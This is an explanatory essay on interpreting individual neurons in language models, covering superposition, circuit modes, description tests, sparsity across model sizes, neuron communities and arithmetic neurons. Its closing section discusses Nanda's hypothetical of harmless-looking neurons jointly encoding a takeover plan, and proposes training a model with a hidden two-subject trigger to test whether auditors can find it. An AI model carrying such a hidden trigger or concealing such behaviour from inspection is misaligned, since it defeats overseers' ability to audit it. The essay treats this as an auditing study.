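One worry is that a neuron's strong activations make it look more selective than it is. Cammarata answered that the weaker activations are mostly on related subjects. Tigges and colleagues' measurements suggest a new answer, that many of these weaker activations can be left undescribed because the model hardly depends on them.

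The test doesn't rule out superposition, however. Suppose only the stronger neuron is kept on each input in the triangle of three features in two neurons. When B is active, (−0.5, 0.87) becomes (0, 0.87), and the readings along A, B and C are 0, 0.75 and −0.75, so B is still the only feature with a positive reading. C can be identified in the same way, and A's activations don't change. The test also removes the negative pole of neuron 1, the only pole with two meanings (B and C), because neuron 2 is stronger whenever B or C is active. A layer can therefore hold more features than neurons and still pass the sparsity test, and its strong activations can be perfectly readable.

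### Sorting a neuron's uses by circuit

Tigges and colleagues study what a neuron does by looking first at its circuits. They trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output, then cluster these subcircuits. Each cluster is a mode, meaning one of the neuron's computational functions. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate a neuron and look for what they have in common, but Tigges and colleagues treat that as a secondary question because the answer depends on what counts as a single concept.

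The paper's appendix describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. The two words share their last three letters, which may or may not be the reason. Suppose that it is, and that the neuron receives these contributions from three earlier ones (the numbers are invented):

| Text | From a neuron for western states | From a neuron for the letters "ado" | From a neuron for storms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
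| "Denver, Colorado" | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| "Boulder, Colorado" | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| "a tornado warning" | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The contributions distinguish Boulder from the tornado, which the totals can't do. As vectors, the two Colorado rows have a cosine similarity of almost 1, while the tornado row has a similarity of about 0.2 to each of them, so clustering would give two modes.

The model can still distinguish the meanings of a mixed neuron like this one, because later neurons can also take input from its neighbours. Two of the paper's case studies examine how the model does this. In the invented example, a later neuron could add the activations of the Colorado neuron and the western-states neuron, subtract 8 and apply a ReLU. If the Colorado neuron's activation equals its total, and the western-states neuron's activation equals its contribution, the result is 4 for Denver, 2 for Boulder and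 0 for the tornado. The later neuron therefore responds only to Colorado, even though one of its two inputs also responds to something else.

Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the vast majority of their causal effect. The others have a small number of modes, which the method can identify. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, a more cautious position than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay.

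The number of modes a neuron has can differ from the number of its meanings. If two unrelated subjects reach a neuron through the same earlier neurons and affect the same later ones, the method will tend to count one mode. It may count two if the English and Chinese words for one subject arrive by separate routes. The finding that neurons have few modes is therefore only indirect evidence in the dispute with Nanda over what counts as a single meaning. Weighting by causal effect also makes rare uses easy to overlook, because a mode that accounts for 1 per cent of a neuron's total effect may account for all of its effect when the text is about tornadoes.

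When researchers work this way, much of the evidence for a neuron's description comes from the neurons before and after it. As with the curve detectors, these neighbours need descriptions of their own, so mistakes can spread from one neuron to the next. But a wrong description is also more likely to clash with something the researchers already know.

*DUNE* (2026) reports neurons with a wider range of uses than some other recent studies do. It presents a method for splitting neurons into subunits and gives three examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to passages on chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method split them into 24, 19 and 24 subunits respectively.

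Those numbers don't show that each neuron has about 20 meanings, any more than ROTATE's 50 rounds did. But the examples are hard to reconcile with one main job per neuron. Chemistry and biology are related, but it is hard to see what web styling shares with conversation. Model size may explain this, since Cammarata expects small models to group things more broadly. The difference in methods may also explain it, since DUNE takes its examples from texts that activate a neuron, while Tigges and colleagues look for modes in its circuits. Applying both methods to the same neurons would help separate the two explanations.

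### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues used AI research agents, which can run experiments on a neuron, to write the descriptions. In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

The judge's task is easy when the comparison passages are random text. The judge needs only a rough idea of the neuron's subject to tell a passage about Colorado from one about cookery, but a passage about Utah would show whether the description is precise. An accuracy of 95 per cent can also mean many false alarms if the neuron seldom fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of the passages where it fires and 95 per cent of those where it doesn't. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would probably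 pick out the right one, along with about 50 wrong ones.

A high detection score doesn't guarantee a single meaning either. In a similar test, the *DUNE* neuron for both mathematical notation and everyday prose scored 0.93 before the researchers split it, while the neuron for both web styling and conversation scored 0.64. Explanations of neurons also change with the dataset, according to a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that Shone and Dunlap cite.

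Simulation is more demanding, because the judge must predict the neuron's activation on each token. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 project, Tigges and colleagues scored the simulated activations by how useful they are to the model. They ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then tested how much of the damage the simulated activations could undo. For strong activations, the simulations undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage.

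The calculation has this form:

share recovered = damage undone by the simulation / most damage that could be undone

Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that increase can be recovered. A simulation of the neuron that lowers the loss by 0.006 has recovered 75 per cent of the recoverable part. This measure has the advantage of weighting errors by their effect on the model, so a description gets little credit for predicting activations that nothing depends on.

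Replacing one neuron is much easier than replacing a layer. If simulated values replaced every neuron at once, errors would accumulate, as they did in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement models. A score of 73 per cent for single neurons therefore doesn't mean that the descriptions together would preserve 73 per cent of what the model does.

In the last test, input synthesis, the judge used the description to write text that would activate the neuron. These texts activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions do more than summarise the examples they were based on. Like feature visualization, however, the test could miss a second, unrelated use of the neuron.

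The descriptions work best where activations are strongest. Tigges and colleagues found this pattern in all three parts of their work, since the model also depends most on strong activations. This helps anyone who wants to understand the model's typical behaviour, but the scores apply to the range where neurons are easiest to describe, and they come from only one model.

### The same test on 23 models

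On 28 November 2026, a pseudonymous group posted a follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post is unreviewed and was the group's first there. It repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models (17 dense and six mixtures of experts) with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

Goodfire had chosen how many neurons to keep and measured the rise in loss. The follow-up instead set a maximum rise of 2.9 per cent and found the smallest share of neurons that kept the loss within that limit. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest.

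But the number of neurons in Gemma 3 grows 36-fold over this range, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, while the share needed on each token falls by less than half. The number needed on each token therefore rises about twentyfold.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
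| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides can cite these results because the share and the number measure different things. The share shows how selective the neurons are, since it equals the proportion of tokens on which the average neuron is included. A typical neuron in the largest Gemma model therefore matters less often than one in the smallest, which fits Cammarata's claim that neurons become narrower as models grow.

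If reading one neuron's description took ten seconds, reading all the descriptions for a single token would take about 39 hours for the smallest Gemma model and 33 days without a break for the largest. Nobody could follow the computation this way, even if every description were perfect. AI agents could read the descriptions, but a person would still need a summary.

The share supports Cammarata less than its direction suggests. In the largest Gemma model, the average neuron is among the strongest on more than one token in five, and a neuron that mattered only for Colorado would be among them far less often. Some neurons may be active on almost every token and pull the average up, so the model could still have many specialised neurons, but the average can't show how many.

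The rise in the number of neurons probably overstates the difficulty too. The rule ranks neurons by how strongly they activate, and other ways of choosing them might need fewer. The permitted rise in loss is also a percentage, which gives larger models less room because their loss starts lower. For example, the loss can rise by 0.10 in a small model that starts at 3.5, but by only 0.06 in a large one that starts at 2.2. The chosen neurons also have to preserve the model's prediction of every possible next token, whereas the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama only had to preserve its preference for one verb form over another. That narrower task is closer to what a researcher usually wants to explain.

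### Experts and the router

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire had tested. Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent leaves out the shared expert, all of whose neurons stay on. Counting them raises the share to about 18 per cent, which implies that the shared expert has around 500 neurons in each layer. The test therefore kept about 820 of some 4,600 neurons, not 320 of 4,096.

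However, keeping the whole shared expert was unnecessary. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12 per cent of them, or around 550 per layer, to stay within the same loss. That is still a smaller share than in any of the Gemma models. Neither percentage counts the experts that the router leaves idle on a given token, so over a long text the average expert neuron is kept much less often than they suggest.

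A second objection concerns selectivity, which the post measures by how few distinct tokens account for a neuron's strongest activations. Expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. If an expert receives only numbers, its neurons will respond most strongly to a few distinct tokens however they work, because they receive no others.

To test this explanation, the group sorted the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models using k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity in those two models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The group hasn't run the check on that model.

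The router is part of the model, so a defender of neurons could reasonably reply that it doesn't matter where the selectivity comes from. If a neuron only receives number tokens, "responds to numbers" is a correct description of its behaviour. The objection matters more when generalising to dense models, which have no router to sort their tokens, so their neurons could be harder to describe than those Goodfire studied.

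### Sparse neurons and readable neurons

Despite its title, the follow-up measures sparsity, not whether anyone can describe the neurons. A neuron can be active rarely and still respond to unrelated things, as Bricken and colleagues had already shown with models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The follow-up's authors plan a labelling study of Cammarata's 90 per cent claim to test whether the neurons can be described.

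Engineers seek the same kind of sparsity to save computation, whether or not anyone can describe the neurons that stay active. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) applies a mask of zeros and ones to the activations of gated neurons. Ranking neurons by their full activation, as in the interpretability tests, would limit the savings because the computer must first multiply the input by both sets of weights. *SGA-Sparse* therefore considers choosing neurons by one factor alone, such as the gate.

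Sparsity can still make neurons easier to read if a model trains with it from the start. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that keeps only its strongest activations during training. GPT-4o mini described 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini was right 86.6 per cent of the time, which is 43 per cent better than for a dense model with the same loss and implies about 61 per cent for the dense model.

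The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. This result shows what training for sparsity can achieve. It doesn't show that removing weak activations from an ordinary model after training would make its neurons readable, since that model was never trained to rely on its strong activations alone.

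When a layer is cut down to its strongest neurons, only a few of its units are active, as in a transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". That would make the choice between neurons and learned features less sharp, at least for those features. In Nanda's one-layer model, however, few of the autoencoder's features matched a single neuron.

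Even when every important neuron has a good description, researchers still need to know which neurons work together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups without specifying in advance what they should do. A group is necessary if ablating it substantially changes the model's predictions, and sufficient if ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers leaves the predictions largely unchanged.

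Some groups are very small. In one case, six neurons, plus four that are always on, were enough to replace all the MLP neurons in six layers, with a median divergence of only 0.053 from the original predictions. But many prompts remain unexplained. The search may have missed the relevant groups, or the model may handle those prompts with computations that no small set of neurons carries out.

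## What reading neurons one at a time leaves out

Even a correct description of every neuron would leave several things hidden. Several neurons may do the same job, so that none seems necessary. A result may exist only in the combined output of a group, or develop over a dozen layers. Thousands of contributions, each too small to notice, may add up to a large one.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire searched for groups of neurons and found examples of redundancy and of computation spread over many layers.

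### Finding groups without choosing a task

The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million that target behaviours known to depend on few neurons. At the last token of each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's top prediction ŷ:

a = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation and p(ŷ) is the probability of the predicted token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

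They then connected neurons that were often in the top five on the same prompts. Neurons that are often in the top five will share many prompts by chance, so the researchers used a z-score, which measures how far the number of shared prompts exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two neurons are each in the top five on 1 per cent of a million prompts. If they are unrelated, they should share about 100 prompts, give or take 10. If they share 200, the z-score is about 10. The researchers kept pairs with at least five shared prompts and a z-score of at least 8.

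The researchers used the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing a network into groups, to sort the connected neurons into what they call communities. The algorithm scores each group by adding up the z-scores inside it and subtracting a fixed amount, γ, for every pair of neurons. Two neurons with a z-score of 100 between them, taken by themselves, belong together if γ is 32 but not if it is 512. No single value suits every mechanism, so the researchers used six and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five on more than a fifth of prompts, and discarded communities of more than 128 neurons.

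Neurons that are often important together need not do anything together, so the researchers tested the communities by ablation on another ten million prompts. They measured the damage as the divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q, summed over all possible next tokens t:

D = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means that its probability has fallen to 82 per cent, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it has fallen to 50 per cent. A community explains a set of layers on a given prompt if it meets three conditions:

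1. Ablating the community's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so the community is necessary.
2. Ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers except the "always on" ones also gives at least 0.7, so the layers themselves matter.
3. Ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers except the community and the "always on" ones gives at most 0.2, so the community is sufficient.

Without the second condition, a community could seem sufficient just because the prompt doesn't depend on those layers.

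### Six neurons for the word after "an"

In English, the word after "an" has to begin with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues found a community of six neurons that promotes such words, with one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75, but without the six neurons it is "crucial".

The researchers tested the community of six neurons on 8,000 random prompts that end in "an". Ablating the community gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons did almost nothing. The prompts where ablating the community had little effect were mostly set expressions such as "to give you an", where the model predicts "example" either way.

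Ablating all the MLP neurons in those six layers, except four that are always on, gave a median divergence of 3.15, lower than from ablating the six neurons alone. The other neurons in these layers hardly matter when the six are present, but they seem to make the prediction worse when the six are missing. No description of a single neuron would include this effect, because it depends on which other neurons are active.

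To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They ablated the other MLP neurons in the six layers, again keeping the "always on" ones, and tested every combination of the six.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Four (all except layers 5 and 14) | 0.65 |
| Three (layers 2, 8 and 13) | 2.20 |
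| Two (layers 5 and 14) | 0.07 |
| Two (layers 5 and 12) | About 0.2 |
| One (layer 14) | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would see the divergence rise by 0.01 at most and conclude that none of them matters. Even the neuron in layer 14, which preserves most of the prediction by itself, makes almost no difference when the other five are present. (These measurements come from a model with most of the six MLP layers switched off, so the exact figures may differ in the intact model.)

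Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. It can arise even if each neuron simply adds its own contribution. Suppose words that begin with a consonant start 3 points ahead, and each of the six neurons adds 2 points to words that begin with a vowel. With all six neurons, the vowel words lead by 9 points and receive 99.99 per cent of the probability. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 7 points, which still gives them 99.91 per cent. Removing all six leaves them 3 points behind, with 4.7 per cent. The six separate effects add up to about half a percentage point, while the joint effect is 95 points. (The numbers are invented.)

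The gradient has the same weakness as single ablations, because a small change to any one neuron makes almost no difference when the lead is large. The researchers could still find the community because they ranked neurons within each layer, where even a very small score can be among the top five.

This complicates one test for a good unit, which is that changing the unit should change the model's behaviour as the unit's description predicts. Each of the six neurons could be correctly described as promoting words that begin with a vowel after "an", yet each would fail the test if researchers ablated it alone. The model may have similar redundancy for the facts that Shone and Dunlap studied, since researchers usually had to change many neurons before it made a mistake.

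Other communities are much less redundant. One has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 and helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the prompt. In a text about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", it makes the model predict "Delta" after "should check the". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so an ordinary ablation would find this neuron. The size of a community doesn't indicate whether its neurons are replaceable.

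A list of the neurons in a community also doesn't show how a computation develops from layer to layer. Nine neurons that determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there" lie in nine different layers, from the first to the 30th. In the curve circuit, researchers could read the weights between layers and see what each step added. Shilov and colleagues haven't yet done this for their communities, so they don't know which neurons carry out successive steps and which repeat the same signal.

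### How many prompts the communities explain

The communities explained at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of the held-out prompts. A single community explained at least four layers on 8.7 per cent of prompts and at least 12 layers on 3.3 per cent. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained a layer on about 6.7 per cent of prompts.

For comparison, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and how often each neuron appeared. In a smaller run on a million prompts, the shuffled communities explained about 3 per cent of prompts and the real ones about 10 per cent, so most of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together. The shuffled communities may have explained prompts when they happened to include one very influential neuron, like the one in the copying community.

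"Explained" has a narrow meaning here, because when a community explains one layer, the attention blocks and the other 31 MLP layers still run normally. The result shows that a few neurons can stand in for that layer's MLP on that prompt, but not that they account for the whole prediction.

The communities also mostly do simple things. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function and put 42 per cent in a class for common phrases, such as "each other". Another 20 per cent lower the probability of a particular word. For example, removing two neurons in layer 29 raises the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74. Only 4 per cent of the communities retrieve information or calculate something. Shilov and colleagues warn that some of these labels may be wrong or too broad.

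The method examines only the last token, so it can't find a group in which some neurons read a number early in the prompt and others use it later. For each value of γ, it assigns a neuron to only one community, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. It leaves out the last two layers, where influence seemed to be spread over more neurons. It also finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones. The researchers therefore don't treat 10.3 per cent as an upper limit on how much of the model small groups could explain.

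### Twenty-eight neurons that add numbers

The six neurons for "an" do similar things, but in other groups each neuron's output is only a fragment of the result. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such a group when they asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "what month is six months after August?"

To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and might have found the answer by moving six places around it. To check this, the researchers took the part of the activations that carries the answer in questions about months and copied it into ordinary addition prompts. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the model gave the sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month.

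The model represents the sum n as a position on several dials at once. On a dial with period T, which returns to its starting point after T steps, the position is

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The period-2 dial shows whether the sum is odd or even, and the period-10 dial shows its last digit. The period-100 dial has a different position for every number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart.

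To find the neurons that set these dials, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely in the subspace that carries the answer. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons met their threshold. Ablating these 28 reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Ablating all the layer's other MLP neurons instead reduced it only to 86 per cent. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so the 28 probably leave out some neurons with long periods.

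The 28 neurons fall into separate clusters, one for each period. A neuron in the cluster for period 10 activates similarly for sums with the same last digit, and it writes to the dial with that period. But each neuron can only push forwards or backwards along its own output vector. To point a dial in any direction, the model has to combine neurons that push along different lines.

A formula from trigonometry shows why several neurons are useful for the calculation too. If α and β are the positions of the two numbers on a dial, as angles, then

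cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β

On the dial with period 5, each step is 72 degrees. For 18 + 4, the first product is −0.25 and the second is 0.56. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.81, the correct value for 22. For 17 + 4, the first product is also −0.25, but the second is −0.56, so the result is 0.31, the correct value for 21. A unit that computed only the first product could not distinguish the two sums.

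Gated neurons suit this because they multiply two weighted sums of the input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, the gate weights seem to respond to one number and the other input weights to the second, at least for questions about months, weekdays and hours. But the formula is an idealisation. A real gate's output is close to zero for negative values, so one neuron can't supply a whole product. In ordinary addition, both sets of weights respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons.

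In questions about time, neuron 8887's gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other factor responds to intervals such as six or eleven hours. Someone could describe this behavior correctly without realizing that the neuron helps the model add.

For the question "four hours after 18:00", the researchers plotted the output of every neuron in four of the clusters. The outputs in each cluster add up to an arrow that points to the position of 22 on that cluster's dial. Even a complete cluster doesn't determine the answer, because the dial with period 5 has the same position for 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22. Identifying the answer as 22 requires reading several clusters together.

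The boundary of such a group is less clear. For ordinary addition, Shilov and colleagues' attribution method ranked only 17 of the 28 neurons among its top 40 in layer 18. For weekdays, it recovered 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had identified. The addition community that Shilov and colleagues found has just eight neurons, spread over layers 18 and 19. Feucht and colleagues also studied only one model, and they haven't worked out how later layers turn 14 into February.

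### Contributions too small to notice

Two of the 28 neurons belong to the dial with period 2. One is active when the sum is odd and the other when both numbers are even. When Feucht and colleagues ablated both, some of the probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers, such as from 14 to 13 or 15. The other dials still gave roughly the right sum. A test that only checks whether the model's top answer has changed could easily miss neurons that sharpen a prediction in this way.

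Much smaller contributions can matter if there are enough of them. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 points to a word's lead over its only competitor. Together they can turn a deficit of 5 points into a lead of 5, which raises the word's probability from 0.7 to 99.3 per cent. Removing any one of them changes the probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point. None would stand out in a ranking, so a method that keeps five neurons per layer would miss nearly all of them. A learned feature can represent many such contributions as one direction. The Arabic-script feature did this where no single neuron represented Arabic.

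In their smaller run, Shilov and colleagues tried to find the important neurons by selecting those with the strongest activations. The resulting communities explained only 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did. Communities based on the gradient alone explained 6.3 per cent, and those based on the product of activation and gradient explained 9.9 per cent. The low figure for activation alone doesn't contradict Tigges and colleagues' finding about strong activations, because they compared each neuron's activations with its own usual range, not with those of other neurons.

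### Harmless neurons in combination

According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. This matters for safety because a neuron for pointed objects, for instance, could also be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

The example is deliberately absurd, but the addition neurons show that combinations of neurons can have a meaning that the individual neurons lack. Checking every combination is impossible, because the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs and more than 10³¹ groups of six. Community discovery narrows the search to neurons that are often important together. But a dangerous plan might occur only in rare circumstances, and might never appear in ten million passages from encyclopaedias and educational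 websites.

Cammarata wants researchers to study how neurons relate, follow data through the network and test their explanations with many experiments, rather than read each neuron in isolation. His comparison with a crossword also suggests an answer to Nanda, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what the others can be doing.

This is a serious reply to Nanda's example. The combination of pointed objects and socks can affect the model only if some later part of the network responds to it. If that part is a neuron, it will need a description too, and "fires when pointed objects and socks occur together" would be strange enough to investigate. Researchers could then follow the neuron's output to see what it does. Cammarata's argument about the car circuit relied on similar reasoning.

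The reply is weaker if the combination acts through many later neurons, each of which changes only slightly. It also doesn't cover combinations that work through attention, which has no MLP neurons to describe. And although researchers can use the surrounding neurons to catch a wrong description, this doesn't confirm that they have noticed every pattern. They can describe each neuron correctly and still miss a pattern across several of them, because none of the descriptions mentions it.

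Researchers could test how much they can learn from the surrounding neurons by training a model to misbehave only when two unrelated subjects occur together. They could then give a second team the model's weights and neuron descriptions, but no examples of the misbehaviour, and see whether that team finds the combination that triggers it.
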